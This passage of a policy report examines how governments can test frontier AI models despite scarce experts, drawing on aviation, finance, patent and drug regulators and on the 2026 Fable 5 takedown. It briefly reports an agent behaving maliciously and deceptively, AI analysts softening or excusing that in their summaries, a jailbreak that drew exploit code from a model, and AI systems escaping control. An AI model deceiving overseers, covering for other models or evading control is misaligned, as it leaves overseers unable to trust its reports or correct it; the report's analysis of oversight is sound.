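Competition could improve the tests. If three firms audit different developers, they will probably try different methods, and a firm that finds a serious flaw others missed should attract business from governments and insurers. A single public body has less reason to replace a method that its staff have spent years building. The threat of losing a license for using obsolete methods would also encourage firms to update them.

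Private firms may also be better protected from politics. The White House reportedly removed a CAISI director after four days, but it can't dismiss a private auditor's staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral technical oversight. However, a hostile administration could still pressure private auditors through their licenses.

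The most obvious objection is that auditors will go easy on their clients. Perhaps a dozen companies would be large enough to need an audit. If four audit firms shared them equally, each would have three clients, and losing one could cost it a third of its revenue. California's ban on tying an auditor's fee to its findings doesn't remove this pressure, because a developer can pay the full fee for a harsh report and hire someone else the next year.

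The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse to keep auditing firms from winning work by being lenient. It would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. This is a good solution, but the proposed fees are opt-in, so a developer that didn't like its auditor might leave unless the law required it to take part.

The draft federal bill would also protect auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by models they had audited. Without this protection, firms might refuse to enter the market, because one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the protection would also remove a strong reason for auditors to be careful. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books, as evidence that concern for their reputation keeps auditors careful. That concern helps, but an auditor's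 reputation suffers only after outsiders discover its failure, which may be too late if a model it approved has helped someone build a weapon.

Another objection is that private auditors would recruit from the same small group of experts as CAISI and the developers. Higher salaries could draw evaluators away from CAISI just as it began supervising the auditors. Auditors would probably also attract some people who would never have worked for the government, so the total number of independent testers should rise, but CAISI could still end up worse off, especially at senior level. To address this, the draft bill would let CAISI pay critical technical experts above the normal federal scale, partly with fees from developers and auditors.

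Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law relies on an auditing profession that doesn't exist. When the bill was in committee, Republican state senator John Curran said nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Lawmakers later clarified who could do the work, but the industry group TechNet still complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

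The delay until 2028 gives firms time to hire and learn, and the law creates demand for their services, but good methods may not exist by then. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessors could have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than internal reviewers, but that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to.

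The hardest objection to answer is that a government too short of experts to test models may be unable to judge its auditors. GAO's findings support this concern. The government doesn't need to repeat every audit, though. Suppose a firm does ten audits and misses a serious problem in three of them. If CAISI repeats two at random and does them well, its chance of catching at least one failure is

1 − (7/10 × 6/9) ≈ 53 percent.

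With four repeats, the chance rises to 83 percent. CAISI could also give every auditor the same model with a known flaw and see who finds it. A licensing system that used either method would need far fewer government experts than auditing every developer, but those experts must be at least as skilled as the auditors and have the same access. If CAISI can't provide that skill, licensing could lead to what the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns about, a system that protects AI companies more than the public.

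### The proposed NIST Foundation

The proposed EPIC Act would create another way to bring in outside help by setting up a nonprofit NIST Foundation that could raise money from companies and philanthropists. Congress has set up similar foundations for the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. IFP says NIST's foundation could pay for large fellowship programs and ambitious partnerships, which are hard to fund through the normal federal budget. CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work.

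The foundation could be especially useful for short-term placements. For example, it might pay a researcher to work with CAISI for a year between jobs, or train chemists to evaluate language models. Neither would require Congress to approve a permanent federal post.

AI companies would be natural donors to the foundation, and their money could influence which subjects get attention even if they had no control over individual tests. A fellowship program funded by OpenAI might support research on Chinese models more readily than research on weaknesses in OpenAI's own. The foundation could reduce this risk by pooling company donations, disclosing them and letting NIST choose the fellows. Using only public money for evaluations of particular companies would be safer still. The bill has already failed to pass in one Congress, so CAISI can't count on it passing.

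### Can AI replace scarce evaluators?

AI models can already do a lot of an evaluator's routine work, such as writing and running test software and sorting through transcripts. Government would gain more if models could also decide which experiments to run, because that normally takes experienced researchers, who are the hardest people for government to hire.

If using an AI model to choose experiments doubled what CAISI learned from each dollar of computing, CAISI could learn as much from $700,000 as it would from $1.4 million with human experts choosing them. A team of eight could then also cover more models without hiring anyone.

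CAISI would still need the eight people. When research has a measurable goal, such as a faster program, researchers can soon tell whether an experiment helped. An overseer often has no known answer to check its results against, for instance when it wants to know whether a model is hiding an ability. A developer can also use the same AI tools to build and test models faster, which gives the overseer more to check. Better tools may therefore keep a small public team from falling further behind, but not help it catch up.

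The best tools also come from the companies under supervision. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze. Reading them all in that time would have required each investigator to read about 72 a day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR described as "often-unreliable". According to the LessWrong discussion, METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident.

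In one case quoted in the discussion, an AI analyst summarized a transcript without making clear that the agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first may have overstated the problem. METR found no specific evidence that either had done this on purpose, but their reports would have misled a careless reader either way. Related models may also miss the same problems or excuse each other's behavior in the same ways.

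Using a competitor's model would help with this, but OpenAI is unlikely to let a tester send its confidential records to Anthropic's servers. A testing body could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, which would keep the records private and prevent the model's developer from withdrawing it. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, which is awkward for CAISI, and open models are still some months behind the best closed ones. That lag may be acceptable for sorting transcripts but not for finding a subtle deception by a newer model.

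Depending on one company's model is also risky for practical reasons. In June, US government export controls took Anthropic's newest models offline, and a testing body that had built its work around them would have needed a replacement immediately. It makes sense for testing bodies to keep systems from at least two developers ready.

Whichever model a testing body uses to review transcripts, people have to check its work. They can hide transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and measure how many the model finds. They can also read a random sample of the transcripts it marked as harmless. If they read 100 and find no misconduct, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of the transcripts marked harmless contain any. In an investigation with 1,300 transcripts, that could leave almost 40 bad ones undiscovered, so investigators looking for a single serious incident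 would need to read many more.

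## What aviation, finance, patents and medicines show

Other public officials depended on experts from the industry they oversee before AI testers did. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design before airlines can fly it, and for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Financial regulators and the patent office have long competed for staff with employers who pay much more. Drug companies pay fees that fund many of the people who review their products. These older cases have produced official inquiries and a lot of data, both of which are still scarce in AI oversight.

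### Boeing and the FAA

Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer such as Boeing runs a unit of employees who check whether a design meets federal rules on behalf of the FAA. Boeing pays these "authorized representatives", but they are supposed to act for the FAA while they do this work, and an FAA office oversees the unit. The arrangement is appealing because Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than anyone else does and much of the checking is routine.

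The arrangement failed with the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. The plane's new MCAS software could push its nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames regulatory capture, a regulator's drift toward serving the industry it oversees. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report in harsh language, but they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

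Much of its evidence concerns information that never reached the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule required Boeing to share the result. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

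In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail at low speed. Within hours it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

Independence was a problem too. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor, for example on lightning protection for another plane, the 787. In a later draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 percent of those who responded believed safety concerns would not be addressed. The FAA already employed people who could recognize these problems, so hiring more would not have helped unless managers listened.

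There is some evidence, though less, that the FAA lacked skill. The DOT Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The agency's guidance also dealt poorly with new technology in old designs. According to airfreight.news' *Watchdog Calls FAA Oversight Still Inadequate After Reforms*, the inspector general found that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources. An engineer with more time might have asked why a system as powerful as MCAS depended on one sensor.

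In 2015, however, a Boeing authorized representative did ask whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS, and Boeing delivered the plane with that weakness anyway. The representative had the skill to find the flaw but worked for the company that wanted the plane certified on time. This is probably the most useful detail in the case for AI oversight, because it shows that an expert inside a company can ask the right question without the regulator hearing it.

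Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, requires the FAA to approve the individual members of delegated units, and penalizes managers who interfere with those members' work. It also limits what the FAA can delegate on critical design features and authorizes money for more technical staff. Most of these changes deal with disclosure and independence. The next year, leaders of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) were still pressing the FAA to carry out the law without delay.

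The FAA accepted all 14 of the DOT Inspector General's recommendations, but the Inspector General doubted that the agency's oversight structure could reliably identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX planes, but it returned part of that job to the company in September 2025. The FAA kept relying on delegation even after 346 people died in two 737 MAX crashes, which suggests that replacing the manufacturer's experts entirely would be very hard.

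### Higher pay at the securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, had a staffing problem similar to CAISI's. In 2002 the SEC's *Pay Parity Implementation* reported that more than 1,300 employees, over 40 percent of its staff, had left in four years. Departing senior lawyers had private-sector offers of $185,000 to $250,000. The SEC also lost out to federal banking regulators, which had their own pay systems and paid up to 40 percent more for similar work.

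A law passed in January 2002 let the SEC match the banking regulators' pay. Average staff turnover fell from 15 percent in fiscal year 2000 to 7.5 percent in fiscal year 2005, according to follow-up notes to GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002). Government Executive's *Job satisfaction increasing at financial regulatory agency* (2004) reported that a GAO survey found employees were happier with their pay and jobs than three years earlier.

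Turnover halved, but most of the fall came before the law. By the SEC's count, it dropped from 13.83 percent in fiscal year 2000 to 8.48 percent in 2001. Private employers were hiring less after the dot-com crash, and in March 2001 the SEC had introduced special pay rates for experienced lawyers, accountants and examiners, which it thought had helped. After 2002 the SEC also received much more money, a faster way to hire and hundreds of new staff, so nobody can say how much of the later improvement came from higher salaries.

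Still, the smaller claim that pay helped is reasonable. The SEC began paying economists more in 2000 and had a net gain of eight over the next two years, when it was having trouble keeping other staff. It aimed to match the pay of other regulators rather than law firms, which was much cheaper. CAISI could do the same if Congress gave it the same freedom over pay.

Keeping staff doesn't guarantee good oversight. The SEC received repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment business, including some after the agency's staff turnover had fallen, but didn't uncover the fraud before it collapsed in December 2008.

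### What a future employer wants

People worry about the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it oversees, mainly because an official might go easy on a future employer. Economists call this rent seeking or a quid pro quo. But under the human capital hypothesis, officials who want a better job might also work harder and enforce the rules more strictly, to build and demonstrate skills. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on whether staff moves had weakened the SEC inconclusive.

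*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) provides some of the best evidence that job prospects make officials tougher. The study traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The study compared cases by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

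SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher enforcers. Lawyers who joined a firm in the top quarter for SEC work had handled cases with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive than those who joined a typical firm. The results held when the researchers controlled for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving, to account for the possibility that better lawyers both win more and get more job offers. But they found signs of weaker enforcement among some lawyers, such as those based in Washington who later joined specialist firms.

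The study could examine only cases that the SEC had chosen to bring. An official who wanted to please a future employer might do it more safely by never opening a case. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made a similar objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found that current and former SEC staff were in contact long before litigation.

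deHaan and colleagues also looked at people moving the other way. In a smaller sample, SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms got neither tougher nor weaker results than their colleagues. This is mildly reassuring about former company employees at UK AISI and CAISI, though the SEC lawyers had mostly not worked for the companies they were now prosecuting.

For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected 34,064 career histories of current and former bank regulators from a professional networking site. They compared moves in and out of regulation with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop unsafe practices, in each state and year. Slightly more regulators left for banks when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if regulators were being lenient to get jobs at banks. Moves into regulation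 rose more, by about 12 percent of a standard deviation when enforcement was one standard deviation higher.

These effects are small and were measured across whole agencies, so they can't show whether a particular examiner did a favor for a particular bank. Lucca and colleagues call their test somewhat naive. They prefer a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which people join a regulator to learn its rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. Such people may have a reason to favor complicated rules, which make their knowledge more valuable, and that would be a drawback of the revolving door even if nobody was lenient.

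The same data confirm that regulators struggle to keep educated staff. The median stay was six years, and people with a master's degree, law degree or doctorate stayed about two years less than others. Of those who started in 1988, 88 percent stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later.

Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found a similar pattern in *Navigating the Revolving Door* (2025), a study of the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Those who had worked in the private sector both before and after leading an agency enforced rules more strictly than the rest. However, the reason may simply be that companies prefer to hire the heads of the busiest and most powerful agencies.

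### Patent examiners and their future employers

The strongest evidence for capture concerns patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves legal protection. Many later join the law firms that file the applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over one million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

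The patent office gives each application to a specialist group and then assigns it to an examiner roughly at random, so examiners can't easily choose weak or strong applications from a favorite firm. The researchers could also compare one examiner's treatment of different firms and different examiners' treatment of the same firm. This is a much more precise test than comparing strict and lenient agencies.

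Examiners who later left for a law firm granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firm that hired them than to other firms. Their approval rate for that firm was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher. They were also more generous to other firms in the same postal area, which might have been potential employers. The patents they granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests the inventions were less valuable.

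Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* points out that these patterns alone can't prove that examiners approved applications to win a job. An examiner might have a good experience with a firm, approve its applications for honest reasons, and then want to work there. But that wouldn't easily explain why the approved patents were worse.

Two further tests make an innocent explanation less likely. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work, while examiners who stayed did not. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that anyone made an explicit deal, and a vague wish not to annoy a possible employer would produce the same results.

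At both the patent office and the SEC, officials seem to have acted in ways that made them attractive to potential employers. The results seem to conflict because those employers wanted different things. Patent firms want their applications approved, while law firms that defend clients against the SEC gain from hiring someone who knows how to build a strong case, and strict enforcement brings them more clients.

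An AI company combines the two. It has a strong reason to hire a tester who found a serious flaw in its safeguards, especially one who reported it privately, but much less reason to hire one who wrote a damaging public report or recommended delaying a launch. Career incentives may therefore make AI testers better at finding flaws but more cautious about what they do with the results.

### Limits on changing jobs

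Governments can restrict what officials do after they leave, but the restrictions may put off good candidates. The United States bars senior officials for a year from contacting their old agency on behalf of a new employer. The rule applies only above a certain base salary. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used payroll data on 22 million federal employees to show that salaries cluster just below that level. Some officials apparently accept slightly lower pay to avoid the restriction.

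Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the same research, estimates that removing all such restrictions would increase leniency by almost 3 percent and the supply of government workers by only 0.07 percent. Tightening them would reduce that supply by about 0.14 percent. These estimates suggest that restrictions limit leniency with little effect on the supply of workers, but they describe federal workers in general. An AI researcher with several offers could easily turn down a government job over a rule that an ordinary applicant would accept.

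The current rule would hardly affect CAISI anyway. The threshold is 86.5 percent of the level II rate for senior political appointees, which for 2026 is

0.865 × $228,000 = $197,220.

CAISI's normal maximum salary is $197,200, including locality pay, which doesn't count toward the threshold. Only a few experts on specially authorized salaries could reach that threshold. An ordinary tester could leave for OpenAI and immediately call former colleagues about its next model, though a separate, permanent ban would stop them from representing OpenAI on a specific matter they had worked on.

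Restricting the jobs officials can take after leaving government wouldn't have prevented the FAA's failures either. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes a study of 6,430 directors and executives at the largest American companies. Of these, 495 had worked in government, including 65 at the Federal Reserve and 13 at the SEC, but few or none came from the FAA, which congressional investigators accused of capture. The study covers only top jobs, so it would miss an engineer who moved to Boeing. Still, delegation and managers who cared about Boeing's schedule were apparently enough to cause the FAA's failures.

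### Company fees for drug reviews

In the early 1990s, companies often waited more than two years for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide on a new medicine, partly because the agency had too few reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies and spend the money on its reviews. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. In return, the FDA agreed to performance goals, which now include deciding on most standard applications in about ten months and most priority applications in about six. For most new drugs, these periods start after an initial filing period.

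The fees made drug reviews faster. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The extra reviewers were one of the main reasons. Hiring more people can speed up reviews without lowering standards.

The evidence on safety is less clear. The same auditors found that about 3.1 percent of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with about 3.5 percent in the eight years after. The comparison covered only a few hundred drugs, so one more withdrawal could account for the difference.

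Deadlines may have done more harm than the fees. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that FDA approvals bunched just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had roughly five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and withdrawals are so rare that reclassifying a few drugs could change the estimate a lot. But it is plausible that deadlines had this effect, because a reviewer who still has an unanswered question two weeks before a deadline must either miss it or decide without an answer.

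The FDA also has a revolving door. Bien and Prasad (2016) found that 15 of 55 medical reviewers who had assessed cancer drugs between 2001 and 2010 later worked or consulted for the industry. This doesn't show that they had been lenient as reviewers.

Fees create less pressure at the FDA than they would at a private AI auditor, because a drug company can't take its application to a competing agency. Industry instead gains influence by negotiating with the FDA over the goals that come with the fee program, which Congress renews every five years. A fee-funded CAISI could safely let developers pay for more testers, but it would be risky to let them bargain over how quickly the testers must finish.

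### How well the comparison fits AI

The FAA can refuse to certify a plane, and the FDA can keep a drug off the market. The SEC can demand documents and take a company to court, and a patent examiner can reject an application. CAISI and UK AISI have no such powers, unlike the EU AI Office.

Testers at CAISI and UK AISI can't approve models, so they have no approval to trade for a job, which makes some forms of capture less likely. But both institutes rely on companies to grant access voluntarily, which puts pressure on the whole institute and not just on employees who want to leave. Boeing, by contrast, had to deal with the FAA.

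Legal powers wouldn't be enough on their own. Boeing needed the FAA's approval but didn't share the 2012 simulator result, because no rule required it to. An AI law that required approval before release but let developers choose which internal tests to disclose would have the same weakness.

The older regulators also have more settled methods. Drug reviewers can ask for randomized trials, in which patients are assigned to treatments at random. FAA engineers can compare a pilot's reaction time with a published assumption of four seconds. AI testers have no methods as settled, even for basic choices such as how many tokens to allow a model.

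Settled methods make leniency easier to detect. Tabakovic and Wollmann could find it because the patent office had made a million similar decisions, assigned them almost randomly and published the results. CAISI has done far too few evaluations, and many of them are unpublished, so a similar study would almost certainly miss any tester who had gone easy on a future employer.

AI testers also have fewer potential employers than patent examiners do. An examiner who annoyed one law firm could apply to dozens of others, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so each company's opinion probably matters more to a tester who wants to stay in the field. Nonprofit evaluators, universities and security firms offer some alternatives, which make it easier for a tester to risk displeasing OpenAI or Google.

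## From test results to decisions

If a government tester finds a serious problem in a frontier model, accountability requires that the tester report it, that someone with authority act on it, and that the public have enough information to judge the action. A shortage of experts is most likely to cause trouble at the start of this process, but in the most dramatic American case so far, most of the trouble came later.

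### How Fable 5 went offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations, which could use it to find and fix software flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and that the government did not object.

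Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios.

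At about 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, but Anthropic didn't comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick that required government approval before any foreigner could use the models, even one living in the US or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received no specific details of the security concern.

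Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar. It also repeats Politico's list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of whom are from CAISI.

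### What CAISI tested and how much it counted

CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. Transformer concludes that this work had little influence on what happened. CAISI has not published the results, so outsiders don't know whether it found anything worrying.

The tests mattered more when the government was deciding whether to let the models return. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials the following Monday. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks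 more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a more flattering account of CAISI's opinion. It says the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true, because very strong safeguards can still have a gap that needs fixing. But without a report from CAISI, the public has to rely on an unnamed official and the company whose safeguards were tested to learn what the government testers thought.

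Technical findings were only part of the reason the models came back. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles also pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

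Anthropic wanted this result, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in the report as nothing new.

The administration's case depended less on this one jailbreak than on whether it could trust Anthropic with such a powerful model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports Sacks's claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". An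 older grievance concerned an earlier Mythos model. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use it, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

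An official told Axios that no other company's model was as dangerous as Mythos. If so, even a minor jailbreak could be a sign that someone would soon find a major one, and a few weeks offline would be a fairly small sacrifice to prevent that.

This is a reasonable argument, and testers could have checked part of it by trying Amazon's technique on harder tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. If it worked, the government had a good reason to act quickly; otherwise, removing Fable 5 achieved little, because attackers could get the same help from other models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities. CAISI could probably have given officials its own answer within days.

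Officials were instead reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. If that report is accurate, the decision-makers' lack of expertise contributed to the episode, even though the Commerce Department already employed specialists who could have advised them.

The government also had no agreed threshold for action. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" for this reason. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The current proposal rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily people can find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests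 are right. Such a scale would be useful, but the companies are writing a standard that governments might use to judge them, so someone outside the industry should at least check how the companies apply it.

The government managed to act without a law written for the purpose, but its legal authority was also a problem. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't designed export controls for public AI systems that people use over the internet. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticized "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

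CAISI may still benefit from this episode. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Anthropic also promised government testers more early access to models and safeguards, help from its staff and a "significant" amount of computing power. These are some of the things CAISI most needs. But they are still only promises, and Anthropic may want to reinterpret them later because it made them under pressure.

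OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and let only a small group of vetted partners use it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". According to Transformer, CAISI played only a peripheral part in that decision too.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On the day Fable 5 came out, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out Trump's June executive order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's story. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government.

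The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Secrecy is sometimes justified because a detailed account of how a safeguard fails can show attackers how to get past it. But testers can usually publish the result and leave out the dangerous details. UK AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest network, but didn't give readers enough detail to repeat the attack. OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent before describing them.

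Republican Senator Ted Budd made a similar case on June 26 in his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Budd supported giving the NSA a large role and accepted that some work might have to stay secret. He asked them to allow publication "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and because CAISI's reports had shown businesses the security flaws in DeepSeek's models. ABC News reported that by August more people in Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

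CAISI still releases some information about its work. NIST has listed the center's work on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August. On November 24 the center published draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is the administration's term for AI, and uplift means how much a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't.) Better methods for measuring uplift would help every tester, but the public can't learn from testing guidance how any particular model performed.

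A selective halt to publication could be worse for CAISI's reputation than a complete one, because the center is also supposed to protect American companies' interests abroad. If it publishes mostly on Chinese models, readers will reasonably wonder whether it has found similar problems in American ones.

The rules for testing are also secret. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that when the White House finished its voluntary framework in August, it didn't even disclose the measures it would use. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

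### Reporting to the White House

On October 12, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

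What happened in June lends some support to the coordination argument. CAISI had relevant results, but the people making the decision apparently took little notice of them. If CAISI's leaders had worked near Cairncross, they might have had more influence. ABC News reports that some people also argue the change could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

Critics fear that the White House could instead influence the findings, for example by softening them to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI result, but there might be none even if someone had. An informal arrangement leaves fewer records than a formal one, and CAISI publishes too little for outsiders to notice a change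 in tone. CAISI's leaders would also now answer to Cairncross, who helped stop its reports in June.

Moving CAISI closer to the White House would be much less worrying if the center could publish without White House permission. It could then advise the president privately, and everyone else could compare his decision with the published evidence.

### The September pact

Trump's voluntary pact of September 2026 relies even more on companies, which are supposed to police themselves. It followed reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. By early November, the administration had not announced any way to monitor the pact.

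Companies are often the first to find a problem in their own models, and a promise to look harder could help. But under self-policing, the same company finds the problem, decides how serious it is and chooses what to tell the public. If companies gave CAISI their internal test results, it could check some of this work with far fewer people than it would need to repeat all the tests. Without a monitor, the pact adds little accountability, even if the government employs many experts.

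When the Associated Press asked about CAISI for a story carried by ABC News, the White House pointed to a new "Super Intelligence Force" and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks was co-chair of that council in June, according to Tom's Hardware. Even a good report can't replace regular tests by people with access to the models.

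### Three governments, three weak points

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
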